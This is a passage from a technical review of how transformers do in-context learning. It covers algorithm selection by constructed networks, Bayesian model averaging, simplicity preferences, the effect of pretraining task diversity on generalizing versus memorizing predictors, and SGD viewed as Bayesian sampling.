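where $d$ is the number of inputs and $N$ the number of examples. With 40 examples, the right penalty is 0.005 for the quieter data and 0.125 for the noisier data. (This is the noise variance divided by the variance of the coefficients, as before. The extra division by $N$ appears because Bai and colleagues average the squared errors instead of adding them up.) The larger penalty pulls the coefficients too far toward zero on quiet data, and the smaller one fits too much of the noise on noisy data.

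The evidence about the noise lies in the *residuals*, the differences between the outputs and what the coefficients predict. To see how strong this evidence is, take the coefficients as known and the two noise levels as equally likely. If the squares of four residuals add up to $S$, the posterior odds in favor of the noisier level are

$$\left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^4\exp\left[\frac{S}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.1^2}-\frac{1}{0.5^2}\right)\right]=\frac{e^{48S}}{625}$$

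A sum of squared residuals of 0.08 gives the noisier level a weight of 0.07, and a sum of 0.16 gives it a weight of 0.78. Sums in this range are unusual, since the average is 0.04 at the quieter level and 1 at the noisier one. Four residuals are therefore usually enough to tell which noise level is present.

In the actual problem the coefficients are unknown too, and the residuals become informative about the noise level only as more examples narrow down the coefficients. The variance of the first output is about 1.01 at one noise level and 1.25 at the other, so a single draw gives little evidence of which level applies. The Bayes-optimal predictor computes both ridge predictions and averages them using posterior weights that depend on the data in a complicated way. Bai and colleagues looked for a more general procedure with nearly the same error, rather than trying to build this calculation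 into a transformer.

### Gradient descent as a building block

Bai and colleagues' procedure needs to fit several methods inside one network. They prove that a transformer with $L+1$ attention layers can approximate $L$ steps of gradient descent on a broad class of convex losses. Each of the first $L$ layers takes one step, and the last layer turns the coefficients into a prediction. The activations in von Oswald and colleagues' construction held only the coefficients' effects on the outputs, but here every position also stores the current coefficients.

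To take a step, a layer needs the slope of the loss for each example, which depends on the current prediction and the true output. Bai and colleagues replace softmax attention with a function that leaves positive scores unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Each attention head supplies one such piece, and sums of these pieces can form any piecewise linear function. For squared error, the slope is the prediction minus the output, so ridge regression needs at most three heads per layer. Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label, has a curved slope function that straight pieces can only approximate. The number of heads in that construction grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

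With a convex loss and a moderate learning rate, an error made in one step doesn't grow in later steps, because a gradient step never moves two sets of coefficients further apart. The total error therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If each of 50 steps is off by at most 0.001, the final coefficients are off by at most 0.05. Bai and colleagues also construct gradient descent on a small neural network, but its loss isn't convex, so the bound on the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

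The number of layers needed depends on the method and the data. For ridge regression, each halving of the error adds a fixed number of layers, proportional to the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its flattest. If that ratio is 5, each halving adds about seven layers. For the Lasso, the feed-forward part of each layer shrinks the coefficients after every step and sets small ones to zero. The general guarantee for the Lasso is weaker, because halving the error requires twice as many layers.

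### Holding out examples

A statistician who doesn't know the right penalty often tries several and checks each on data that played no part in the fitting. Bai and colleagues build this routine into a single pass through a transformer:

1. Markers in the input divide the examples into a training part and a validation part.
2. Separate attention heads fit $K$ methods to the training part, such as ridge regression with $K$ different penalties.
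3. Three more layers compute the loss of each fitted method on the validation part. They output a weighted average of the methods whose loss is within a small tolerance of the lowest.

The result's expected loss exceeds that of the best fitted method by at most the tolerance plus the largest error in the validation estimates. The drawback is that the validation examples can't be used for fitting.

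For linear relations with $K$ possible noise levels, Bai and colleagues prove that a transformer with $O(\log N)$ layers and $O(K)$ heads can come close to the Bayes-optimal predictor. The gap is at most

$$O\left(\left(\frac{\log K}{N}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

where the $O$ hides constants. Extra candidates are cheap, since going from two noise levels to four raises the bound by only 26 percent. Extra accuracy is expensive, and halving the bound takes eight times as many examples. With two noise levels and 40 examples, the expression inside the $O$ is 0.26. Always predicting zero would have a loss of about 0.5 on the scale of the theorem, not counting the noise, so the guarantee says little about sequences of that length.

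It does show that a generic routine can replace a calculation that differs from problem to problem. The proof also shows that at each noise level, not just on average, the constructed network comes close to the predictor that has the true level from the start. This is possible because enough examples leave hardly any uncertainty about the noise.

### Checking the labels first

Sometimes a simple summary of the data is enough to choose a method, and fitting every candidate would be wasteful. Bai and colleagues' second construction computes such a summary from the examples and uses it to choose. Their example is choosing between classification, where every label is 0 or 1, and regression, where labels can be any number.

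The test gives each label a score of 1 if it is exactly 0 or 1. The score falls linearly to 0 at a small distance ε from these values and is 0 beyond that. The average score is 1 for classification data and well below 1 for most regression data. The score function has two narrow triangular peaks, each a sum of three straight pieces, so one attention layer with six heads can compute the average exactly. The rest of the network then outputs the logistic regression prediction if the labels are binary and, with high probability, the least squares prediction if they vary continuously.

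Bai and colleagues describe this as a toy problem. A similar test could measure how strongly the inputs correlate with the outputs and make the network predict only if there is enough signal. Such tests work when one simple number separates the cases. To choose a ridge penalty, the network would need a summary of the noise, which is hard to compute before fitting anything.

### From existence to training

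The constructions set the weights by hand. To connect them with training, Bai and colleagues consider the network with the lowest average loss on $n$ pretraining datasets, among all networks of a given size with bounded weights. For mixed noise levels, its expected loss exceeds the Bayes-optimal loss by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K^3d^2}{\sigma_{\min}^4\,n}}+\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{\sigma_{\min}^{2/3}}\left(\frac{\log K}{N}\right)^{1/3}$$

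up to constants, logarithmic factors and a small term for the confidence level. Here $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest noise levels. More pretraining datasets reduce only the first term. The second is the error of the validation routine itself, which shrinks only with longer datasets.

This bound requires more pretraining datasets for low-noise data, because the ridge penalty is then small and gradient descent needs more layers to converge. Halving the lowest noise level multiplies the required number of datasets by 16. With two noise levels, 20 inputs and a lowest noise level of 0.1, reducing the bound's first term to 0.1 takes about 3 billion datasets, ignoring constant factors.

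The bound holds because training searches over a class of networks that includes the hand-built one, so the best network in the class does at least as well. With enough datasets, the trained network performs nearly as well as the best one. Like the other theorems on pretraining, this result assumes that the optimizer finds the minimum. The argument doesn't require the trained network to hold out examples or run gradient descent, so it guarantees performance without establishing how the network achieves it.

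### Trained networks on mixed data

In experiments, ordinary training does much better than the bound suggests. Bai and colleagues trained a network with GPT-2's design on sequences of up to 40 examples. Half the sequences had noise 0.1 and half had noise 0.5. At both noise levels and at every length, the network's error nearly matched that of ridge regression with the right penalty. After 20 examples, the right penalties are 0.01 and 0.25. No fixed penalty does well at both noise levels, and the trained network outperformed ridge regression with any single penalty.

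Networks trained at only one noise level were near-optimal at that level and worse at the other. The ability to handle both therefore came from the mixed training data, and not every transformer trained on regression has it.

In a similar experiment, a single network matched least squares on regression data and logistic regression on classification data, again at every length. Bai and colleagues also tested a 12-layer network with the attention function from their theory. After training on four noise levels from 0.1 to 1, it approached the best ridge predictor at both 0.1 and 0.5. This design did less well on a sparse relation in which only three of 20 inputs mattered, even when it was trained on nothing else. It beat least squares but matched the Lasso only for some choices of the penalty.

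No single penalty could have produced the results at both noise levels, so the network's predictions must depend on evidence about the noise. This is good evidence for the claim about behavior, but several procedures could produce that behavior. The network might compare two ridge fits on held-out examples, estimate the noise and compute a penalty from it, or average the two ridge predictions by their posterior weights. Bai and colleagues conclude only that a network that does well on sufficiently different tasks is probably selecting among methods to some extent, and they list its internal workings as an open question.

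### Picking a method or averaging

A predictor that picks one method and a predictor that averages several often make nearly the same forecasts. Suppose the two ridge fits predict 1.0 and 0.6 for a new input, and the second has a posterior weight of 0.78. Averaging gives 0.69 and picking gives 0.6. In general, using only the method with weight $w$ instead of the average adds an expected squared error of

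$$(1-w)^2\times(\text{difference between the predictions})^2$$

which is 0.008 in this case. The cost is small whenever one method clearly dominates or the methods agree.

Early in a sequence from the noise experiment, the examples don't clearly favor either noise level, but the two ridge predictions are nearly the same. After one example, they typically differ by about 0.045 for a new input. Picking one instead of averaging them would add about 0.0005 to a total squared error of about 1. An error curve that tracks the best ridge predictor therefore can't show whether the network picks one or averages them.

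More sensitive tests would use datasets for which the posterior is divided and the methods disagree. An experimenter could raise the noise in a dataset step by step and watch the prediction, which would jump from one ridge fit to the other if the network picks a method and change gradually if it averages them. An experimenter could also reorder the examples. Moving one from the training part to the validation part changes the result of a validation routine, but the posterior doesn't depend on order. The distinction between picking and averaging isn't absolute, because the routine of Bai and colleagues averages methods with nearly equal validation loss. It still weights them by their performance on a few held-out examples, rather than by the probability of the whole dataset.

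*In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) used a mixture in which picking and averaging differ much more. Both families are linear relations with ten inputs and no noise. The first coefficient is always 3 in one family and always −3 in the other. In both families, the other nine come from a normal distribution with variance 1. With no examples, averaging sets the first coefficient to zero and has an expected squared error of 18, while picking a family at random has an expected squared error of 27.

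The difference lasts for the first few examples. If the first example has a first input of 1, an output of 3, and other inputs whose squares add up to 9, the odds are 7.4 to 1 that the first coefficient is 3. Averaging sets this coefficient to 2.28, whereas picking the more likely family sets it to exactly 3.

Panwar and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on equal numbers of sequences from both families. They measured its error. They also gave it the same examples with 20 different test inputs and solved for the coefficients that would produce its predictions. At every length, both the errors and the coefficients were almost identical to those of the exact Bayesian average. A network that picked one family would have differed visibly from the average on short sequences.

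This result is better evidence for averaging than the noise experiment is for either account, but it comes from a mixture in which almost the same method suits both families. Panwar and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of ordinary, sparse and sign-valued linear relations, and on some mixtures that included decision trees and small neural networks. Those networks did as well on each family as networks trained on that family alone. They compared these networks with other networks and standard methods, so the results can't separate picking from averaging as clearly. Early in a sequence, Feder and Urbanke's networks also came close to the exact average of three families.

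Panwar and colleagues go further, arguing against Bai and colleagues that a network need not recognize the task and then solve it, because the formula for the Bayesian average does both at once. The formula does make a separate decision unnecessary. But a network could still compute how well each family explains the data in one place and each family's prediction in another, then combine them. The match in coefficients is evidence against an early, irreversible choice of family, but predictions alone cannot show whether recognition and solution are separate steps inside the network.

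### Why the simpler family can win

Selection is harder to explain when one family contains the other. Any relation with ten relevant inputs is also a relation with 20 inputs in which ten coefficients are zero. The larger family can therefore fit every dataset at least as well, so a predictor that selected by fit alone would never choose the smaller one.

Posterior weights favor the smaller family without any added penalty. For example, one family might contain only a fair coin, and another might contain every possible bias, all equally likely. A particular sequence of ten throws with five heads has probability 1/1,024 under the first family and 1/2,772 under the second, because the second also assigns probability to lopsided sequences. The fair coin is therefore favored by 2.7 to 1, even though the flexible family contains it. With nine heads in ten throws, the flexible family is favored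 by 9.3 to 1.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested whether transformers show this preference. They trained a network on Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on either the latest symbol (order 1) or the latest three (order 3). An order-1 chain is a special case of an order-3 chain. For a long sequence $X$ of length $T$ with $V$ possible symbols, the probability that the order-$s$ family gives to the data is approximately

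$$\log P(X\mid s)\approx\text{log-likelihood of the best fit}-\frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T$$

The factor $V^s(V-1)$ is the number of free probabilities. With three symbols, that is 6 for order 1 and 54 for order 3. If the data come from an order-1 chain, both families fit about equally well, so the second term favors order 1. If the data come from an order-3 chain, the order-3 family's advantage in fit grows in proportion to $T$ and eventually outweighs its larger penalty, which grows only with $\log T$.

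The trained network followed this pattern on sequences of 300 symbols. For new order-1 chains, its forecasts were close to how often each symbol had followed the latest one. For order-3 chains, they were close to how often each symbol had followed the latest three. Deora and colleagues found the same behavior with chains of orders 1 and 2, and with simple random grammars.

They also trained networks on noiseless linear relations, some of which used all 20 inputs and others only the first ten. With between 10 and 19 examples, many sets of 20 coefficients fit the data perfectly. When the relation used only ten inputs, the networks' predictions were much closer to the least-squares solution restricted to those ten coefficients. This choice is easy for a Bayesian predictor because, without noise and with more than ten examples, ten coefficients would fit data from a 20-input relation exactly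 with probability zero. The Markov chains are a more demanding test because their evidence is never this decisive.

The preference for simplicity depends on the pretraining data. Networks trained only on order-3 chains didn't switch to the simpler statistics when given order-1 sequences. Panwar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with functions made of waves of different frequencies. The network preferred low frequencies when they were more common in pretraining, but not when all frequencies were equally common. An apparent preference for simplicity can thus be the posterior for a prior that includes simple families.

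*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) traces the preference for simple models to the training objective. The total log loss from predicting a sequence item by item is also the length of the sequence when compressed using those predictions. A learner that fits an elaborate model to the first few items will predict the next ones badly, which increases this length. Training on next-item prediction therefore rewards learners that keep their models simple until the data justify more complex ones.

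To test this, they changed only what the network had to predict. The control network predicted the output for an input that had already appeared among the examples, so its training rewarded a close fit to past data. Both networks had to compress the examples into a short summary, which kept the control from looking up the answer. On short sequences, the control predicted new outputs less accurately than the ordinary network, and the gap was larger on harder tasks. Given 15 noisy examples from a straight line or cubic curve, the control fitted wiggly, high-degree polynomials, while the ordinary network inferred curves close to the true ones. With many examples, the two did equally well, as expected, because more data leaves little room to overfit.

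Log loss equals code length exactly, but the link between short codes and simple models is looser. Code length also depends on which regularities the learner picked up in pretraining, so a rule that is short to write down can need a long code if the learner has never seen anything like it. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that the objective alone guarantees little. On a code-breaking task based on the game Mastermind, their transformers underfitted long sequences, and a small network trained from scratch on the examples did better. The network design that predicted best also varied by task.

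Both groups ran small tests on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, with mixed results. Deora and colleagues gave it strings of bits whose labels matched both the first bit and the majority of three other bits. On new strings where these two rules disagreed, it usually followed the first bit. When the examples ruled out the first-bit rule, it agreed more with the majority rule. Elmoznino and colleagues found that it did worse on Mastermind than a baseline that used only the frequencies of past answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can compute the right posterior for GPT-4's training data, so its choice of the first bit may reflect how common such rules are in text more than any general preference for simplicity.

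### A selection mechanism seen in attention

All of the evidence so far about trained networks concerns their predictions. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) examined the internal workings of networks that have to select among methods. As in the sources that D'Angelo and Flammarion studied, all sequences share one transition table, but here each symbol depends on the one a fixed distance, or *lag*, before it. The lag stays the same within a sequence but can differ between sequences. If the possible lags are 1, 2 and 3, the network has to infer which one produced the sequence.

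Their construction uses three attention layers:

- In the first layer, each position divides its attention among the symbols one, two and three places back according to each lag's share of the responsibility for the current symbol, the same quantity that D'Angelo and Flammarion use.
- The second layer collects the shares from all earlier positions. It uses one head per lag, arranged so that shares belonging to different lags don't mix.
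- The third layer turns the average share of each lag into an attention weight, by multiplying it by a number β and taking the exponential. It then copies the symbol at the chosen distance from the next position, and the output layer looks up that symbol's row in the transition table.

The network thus weights the lags by their average shares, not by their posterior probabilities. The two weightings can disagree because one nearly impossible symbol can make the product of a lag's probabilities tiny, but it can lower the sum of the lag's shares by at most one. Suppose lag 1 gives four observed symbols probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01, while lag 2 gives each of them 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities favors lag 2 by 3.75 to 1. But the average shares are 0.508 for lag 1 and 0.492 for lag 2, so with β at 100, as in the researchers' construction, lag 1 gets five times as much weight as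 lag 2.

Over long sequences such cases average out, as long as the true lag has the highest expected share. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion prove this for two lags and some other special cases, and support it with simulations for the rest. A large β then makes the third layer attend only to the most likely lag. With a smaller β, the layer would blend the lags.

They trained standard transformers and a simplified version without feed-forward parts on sequences of 128 symbols. With three layers and enough heads, the networks matched the construction and the predictor that picks the most likely lag. None of the two-layer networks they tried could solve the task. In the trained networks, the third layer usually concentrated on one position, so the networks picked one lag more than they averaged over several. But with two possible lags and short sequences, where averaging can help most, their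 forecasts appeared closer to those of the Bayesian average.

The evidence about mechanism comes from the attention patterns, which for lags of 3, 5 and 7 were nearly identical to those of the construction in the first and third layers. In the first layer, the learned attention scores were proportional to the logarithm of the transition table. In the second layer, the trained networks had a similar diagonal pattern but combined the shares somewhat differently. Networks with fewer heads than lags did better than the corresponding construction by packing the information in a way that the researchers could not interpret.

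This agreement is much more specific than a match in average error, because the construction predicts where each layer should attend. To show that the third layer's choice depends on the stored shares, an experimenter would still have to raise those shares for one lag and check whether attention moves to that lag's position. Another test would be to use sequences like the four-symbol example, where average shares and posterior probabilities favor different lags.

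The mechanism is also specific to sources with a known transition table, where attention can calculate the evidence for each lag directly. A regression network has no such table and must estimate coefficients before it can estimate the noise. We therefore can't tell from the attention patterns for lags whether a regression network holds out examples, as the construction of Bai and colleagues does. An experimenter could test this by checking whether some examples affect the choice of penalty but not the fitted coefficients.

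## When does a network learn a general method, and when only its training tasks?

The argument for near-optimal prediction assumes that pretraining draws a new source for every sequence, but training often reuses a finite list of tasks. If a network sees sequences from only 64 linear relations, the predictor with the lowest training loss identifies which of the 64 produced the data and applies its coefficients. It cannot fit a 65th relation, however many examples it gets.

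Networks trained on a long enough list of relations can learn, instead of this predictor, a method that also works for relations they have never seen, even though it does slightly worse on the training tasks. Whether that happens depends on the number and variety of the tasks, the length of training, and which solutions training reaches most easily.

### Recognizing a relation or estimating it

Suppose an experimenter draws the coefficients $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$ of $M$ linear relations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and pretrains a network on only these relations. Two predictors are then Bayes-optimal, each for a different prior.

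The *memorizing predictor* has a prior that covers only the relations on the list. After examples $(x_j,y_j)$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, it averages the listed coefficients and gives more weight to those that fit the examples better:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

The *generalizing predictor* has a prior that covers the whole normal distribution. It is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance:

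$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=\big(X^{T}X+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}X^{T}y$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the example inputs, and $y$ contains the outputs.

Suppose each relation has one coefficient, the list of training coefficients contains only 0.5 and 2, and the noise variance is 0.25. The true coefficient is 1.2, which isn't on the list. After one example with input 1 and output 1.2, the memorizing predictor estimates 1.14 and the generalizing predictor 0.96. After ten examples with input 1 and an average output of 1.2, the memorizing predictor estimates 0.57 and the generalizing predictor 1.17. The extra data make the memorizing predictor's estimate worse because they shift almost all of its weight to 0.5, the listed value closer to 1.2.

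### How many tasks are enough?

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues made thousands of classification tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the pixels by a random matrix and permuted the labels. A transformer received labeled images from one task and had to label the next image.

With few training tasks, the transformer labeled images from those tasks correctly from the start, and the examples did not improve its accuracy. With more tasks, its accuracy rose as it saw more examples, but only on tasks from its training. The transformer needed at least 8,192 training tasks to also learn from examples of new ones. After 99 examples, it labeled 74 percent of digits correctly in new tasks and 62 percent of images in a collection of clothing pictures it had never seen. An ordinary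 classifier, updated by gradient descent after each of the same examples, reached 70 and 51 percent. On small color photographs of objects, the transformer labeled only 19 percent correctly.

These results don't show whether the network departed from the optimal predictor for its training tasks. A longer list of training tasks covers the space of possible tasks more densely, so even a perfect memorizing predictor would do better on new tasks as the list grew. To separate the two explanations, experimenters need tasks for which they can compute both the optimal predictor for the training list and the one for the whole space of tasks.

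In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences. Each sequence contained up to 16 examples of a linear relation with eight inputs and noise variance 0.25. They varied only the number of different relations used to generate the sequences.

With up to about 64 relations, the network's error closely matched the memorizing predictor's. The network predicted optimally on the listed relations and poorly on new ones. As the list grew, the network's error moved toward ridge regression's. With 32,768 relations, the network did as well as ridge regression on new relations, while the memorizing predictor still did much worse.

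Behaving like ridge regression helped the network on new relations, but it made the network's expected loss on the listed relations higher than that of the memorizing predictor, which has the lowest possible. Knowing the list would still have helped the network. At this noise level, the 15 examples before the last prediction carry about 22 bits of information about the coefficients on average, and picking one relation out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, so a predictor with the list could often identify the relation before the sequence ended. Raventós and colleagues call the network's behavior non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the prior that generated its training data.

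Raventós and colleagues tested whether more training would close this gap by doubling and quadrupling the number of sequences per relation. With 1,024 to 16,384 relations, the networks moved away from ridge regression and toward the memorizing predictor. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 relations, more training moved them closer to ridge regression instead. The researchers infer that the switch would become abrupt with unlimited training, but they are extrapolating from at most four times as much data.

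The network does not seem to be just memorizing the list imprecisely, which would be a simpler explanation. The researchers tested this by replacing each listed relation in the prior with a narrow normal distribution around it, using the width that worked best on new relations. The transformer still outperformed the resulting predictor.

The threshold also grew slowly. It roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about 2¹⁴ relations for eight inputs to 2¹⁶ for 32, whereas the number of relations needed to cover the space evenly grows exponentially. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training, lowered the threshold but made networks above it match ridge regression less closely. Widening the network's internal lists of numbers from 128 to 1,024 entries had no visible effect. Raventós and colleagues suspect that training has a built-in tendency toward simpler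 solutions that acts like weight decay.

### Why the general method can come first and then fade

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this suspicion into a formula. They trained transformers in three settings, each with a finite list of $D$ tasks:

- **Urns.** Each task is an urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts the next ball. The generalizing predictor is the add-one rule applied to the counts so far. The memorizing predictor averages the listed urns by their posterior weights.
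- **Linear regression.** The tasks are noisy linear relations, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues.
- **Classification.** The network sees noisy copies of items with their labels, then has to label another noisy copy of one of those items. It can retrieve the label from a memorized list of items or copy it from the matching item in the sequence.

Researchers measured how far networks' predictions were from those of the memorizing and the generalizing predictor at many stages of training. One of the two predictors described the network well, except near the boundary between them. Networks trained on longer lists of tasks were more likely to behave like the generalizing predictor. With lists of intermediate length, networks often behaved like the generalizing predictor first and then like the memorizing one as training continued, an effect known as *transient generalization*.

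Wurgaft and colleagues describe the network's forecast as a weighted average of the two:

$$Q_{\text{network}}\approx\pi\,Q_{\text{mem}}+(1-\pi)\,Q_{\text{gen}}$$

The weight $\pi$ depends on the number of training steps $N$ and on the list:

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)$$

The first term measures evidence from the training data. $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average training loss is than the general predictor's. The researchers assume that a network's loss falls along a power law, so in their model the effect of $\Delta L$ grows with training, but more slowly than the number of steps. The second term penalizes complexity. $K$ is the compressed length of a program for each predictor, including any data the program needs. The memorizing program has to contain all $D$ tasks, so its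 penalty grows with $D$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the complexity penalty is 20, and the evidence term reaches 10 after 10,000 steps. The memorizing predictor then has a weight of 0.003 after 20,000 steps, 0.5 after 40,000 and 0.99 after 60,000. The general method has more weight at first because its program is shorter, and it loses weight as the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss accumulates. If a longer list doubled the penalty to 40, the crossover would move from 40,000 to 160,000 steps. A longer list also tends to shrink $\Delta L$, which delays the crossover further.

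The formula's only free parameters are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The researchers fitted them to the predictions of networks from 11 training runs at some combinations of $N$ and $D$, then tested the formula on other combinations. They repeated this for 72 variants of the three settings. On average, the formula explained 97 percent of the variation in the regression predictions and agreed with 92 percent of the classifications. For urns, the rank correlation between the formula's forecasts and the networks' was 0.97.

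Any formula that shifts smoothly between the right two predictors would fit such data fairly well. Predicting where and how fast the shift happens is harder, and the fit got worse without the assumed power law or the complexity penalty. The formula also implied that the time before generalization fades should grow more than proportionally with the length of the list. The urn experiments confirmed this, except that the last two crossovers came later than predicted.

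The account is more flexible than its three fitted values suggest, because those values depend on the setting and the network. For example, networks with wider feed-forward layers memorized more, which the formula fits with a smaller $\beta$. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that compressed program length is only a rough measure of how hard a method is for a transformer. Carroll and colleagues used a different theory to derive a similar trade-off between loss and complexity for regression. Their measure of complexity depends on the network's design, and they could test the trade-off only qualitatively.

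The formula conflicts with the idea of a fixed threshold. Raventós and colleagues had concluded that above the threshold, more training only strengthens the general method. But in the urn setting, networks trained on long lists of tasks still drifted slowly toward the memorizing predictor. On Wurgaft and colleagues' account, networks above the threshold would also cross over to memorizing, but training ends before they do. The training needed to reach the crossover can grow without limit as the two predictors become more alike, so for long lists it may be impossible in practice to tell the two accounts apart.

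They also dispute the label "non-Bayesian", because a learner with a prior preference for short programs could rationally choose ridge regression until the data justified a longer program. In this sense, "Bayesian" describes the choice between predictors during pretraining. Both groups agree that the resulting network can be suboptimal for its training tasks.

In the model averaging from the earlier experiments on mixed families, the weights change as the examples in a sequence favor one family, but the formula's weight $\pi$ depends only on pretraining. A fully Bayesian predictor that gave the general method a weight of only 1 percent would still switch to it when a sequence fitted none of the listed tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from listed tasks, where this difference matters least.

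### When two solutions fit the training data equally well

In regression, a network that learns the general method has a higher training loss than one that learns only its training tasks. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a general method and a shortcut both reach perfect training accuracy. Each sequence contains a trigger symbol twice, and the network has to repeat the symbol that followed the first trigger.

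In the training sequences, the same number of irrelevant symbols comes before each trigger. If there are three, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. A network can find the earlier trigger and copy the symbol after it, as an induction head does. It can also use a positional shortcut, copying from position $(9+1)/2=5$. The shortcut fails when the gaps differ. With one irrelevant symbol before the first trigger and five before the second, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3.

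Kawata and colleagues prove that the variety of gap lengths in training determines which method wins. If a gap of length $\ell$ has probability $q_\ell$, the deciding quantity is

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

The network learns the induction head when $R$ is low and the shortcut when $R$ is high. $R$ is 1 if every gap has length 3, 0.27 if lengths 3 to 8 are equally likely, and 0.20 if lengths 13 to 18 are equally likely.

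The ratio comes from the first steps of gradient descent. Each gap length strengthens a different link between two positions, so each positional link gets a weaker signal when there are more gap lengths. The link between a trigger and the symbol after it is the same for every gap length, so its signal adds up. But more kinds of trigger symbol divide this signal among them, and the critical value of $R$ falls in proportion. The general method is therefore easier to learn with more gap lengths and harder with more kinds of trigger, and a count of distinct training tasks doesn't distinguish the two.

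The proof covers a network with one attention layer after a single large training step on each of its two weight matrices. It also assumes that each position already contains the preceding symbol, so the network has to learn only the second of an induction head's two steps. In experiments with three-layer transformers and ordinary training, Kawata and colleagues saw the same shift from shortcut to induction head as the gaps became more varied, though the transition was less sharp.

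### Does weight training itself resemble Bayesian inference?

A preference for simple solutions could come from the optimizer, or from the network's design. Most settings of the weights might produce simple functions, in which case almost any search that fits the data would tend to find one. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on networks that classify images, film reviews and radar data. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training on small random batches of data.)

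Their prior probability of a function $f$ is the chance that randomly chosen weights produce it. For training data $S$ without noise, the posterior of any function that fits is

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. One could sample from this posterior by drawing random weights again and again and keeping only the networks that classify the training data perfectly. The question is whether gradient descent returns the same functions with the same frequencies.

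Mingard and colleagues compared how often gradient descent finds a function with that function's posterior probability. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starts, and counted two copies as the same function if they gave the same labels to a set of test items. They estimated the posterior with Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks exactly. The posterior probabilities of different functions varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude and strongly favored simple functions with few test errors. Gradient descent found the same functions, and how often it found each one correlated closely with its posterior probability for several network designs and optimizers.

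So for these classifiers, most of the preference for simple functions comes from the way weights map to functions. The optimizer also matters, since changing it or the batch size shifted the frequencies measurably. The estimate of the posterior is the weakest part of the evidence. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences in 2020 when they approximated the posterior of finite networks by random sampling. The experiments also covered only tasks with two classes and defined functions by their labels on the test items, so they don't show how similar the networks were on other inputs.

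*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives stricter conditions for an exact match. Training would sample weights from the posterior if the gradient noise had the right size, stayed constant and was equally strong in every direction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyzes training with a constant learning rate, which keeps the weights moving around an optimum. With suitable settings, the distribution of these weights approximates the posterior. Ordinary training instead lowers the learning rate so that the weights converge.

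When Wurgaft and colleagues lowered the learning rate, their networks stayed closer to the predicted path from generalizing to memorizing, at least early on. Their formula therefore probably doesn't depend on the kind of sampling that the 2017 theory describes. The formula's complexity penalty has more in common with Mingard and colleagues' prior, but the connection is loose. Mingard and colleagues measured a preference among fixed ways of labeling images, whereas ridge regression and a memorized list are learning procedures. The compressed length of a procedure's program also need not match how often random weights produce that procedure.

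### Relations outside the training families

Above the threshold, Raventós and colleagues' networks handled new relations, but those relations came from the same normal distribution as the listed ones. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni examined relations outside the training families. They first trained a 12-layer transformer on a mixture of linear relations, some using all 20 inputs and others only two. On each kind, the network did nearly as well as one trained on that kind alone, so having to choose between the families barely reduced its accuracy.

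They then tested relations with other numbers of relevant inputs. With about four, the network's predictions after 16 examples lay between those of the two specialized networks, and its error was no higher than theirs. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the mixture would have considered only the 20-input family, because the data contained no noise and 16 exact examples from a relation with four relevant inputs rule out every relation with two. The network had apparently learned a softer rule that doesn't fully exclude relations that nearly fit the examples.

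That flexibility didn't extend to families that differ more. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a network on straight lines and cosine waves of a single input. It predicted each kind well, but its predictions for the sum of a line and a wave were erratic unless one of the two dominated. The network also coped with wave frequencies that were rare in training, but broke down as they became extreme. The average frequency in training was 1, and fewer than one wave in ten million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

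Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may come more from the coverage of the pretraining data than from any general ability of transformers. After a few exact examples of a line plus a wave, both training families have probability zero, so Bayes's rule for the training mixture gives no forecast, and the training objective doesn't favor a sensible prediction over an erratic one. The failures therefore don't show that training fell short of its optimum. When the altered source still has a well-defined optimal response, networks can follow it closely, as Feder and Urbanke's transformers did on scrambled symbols.

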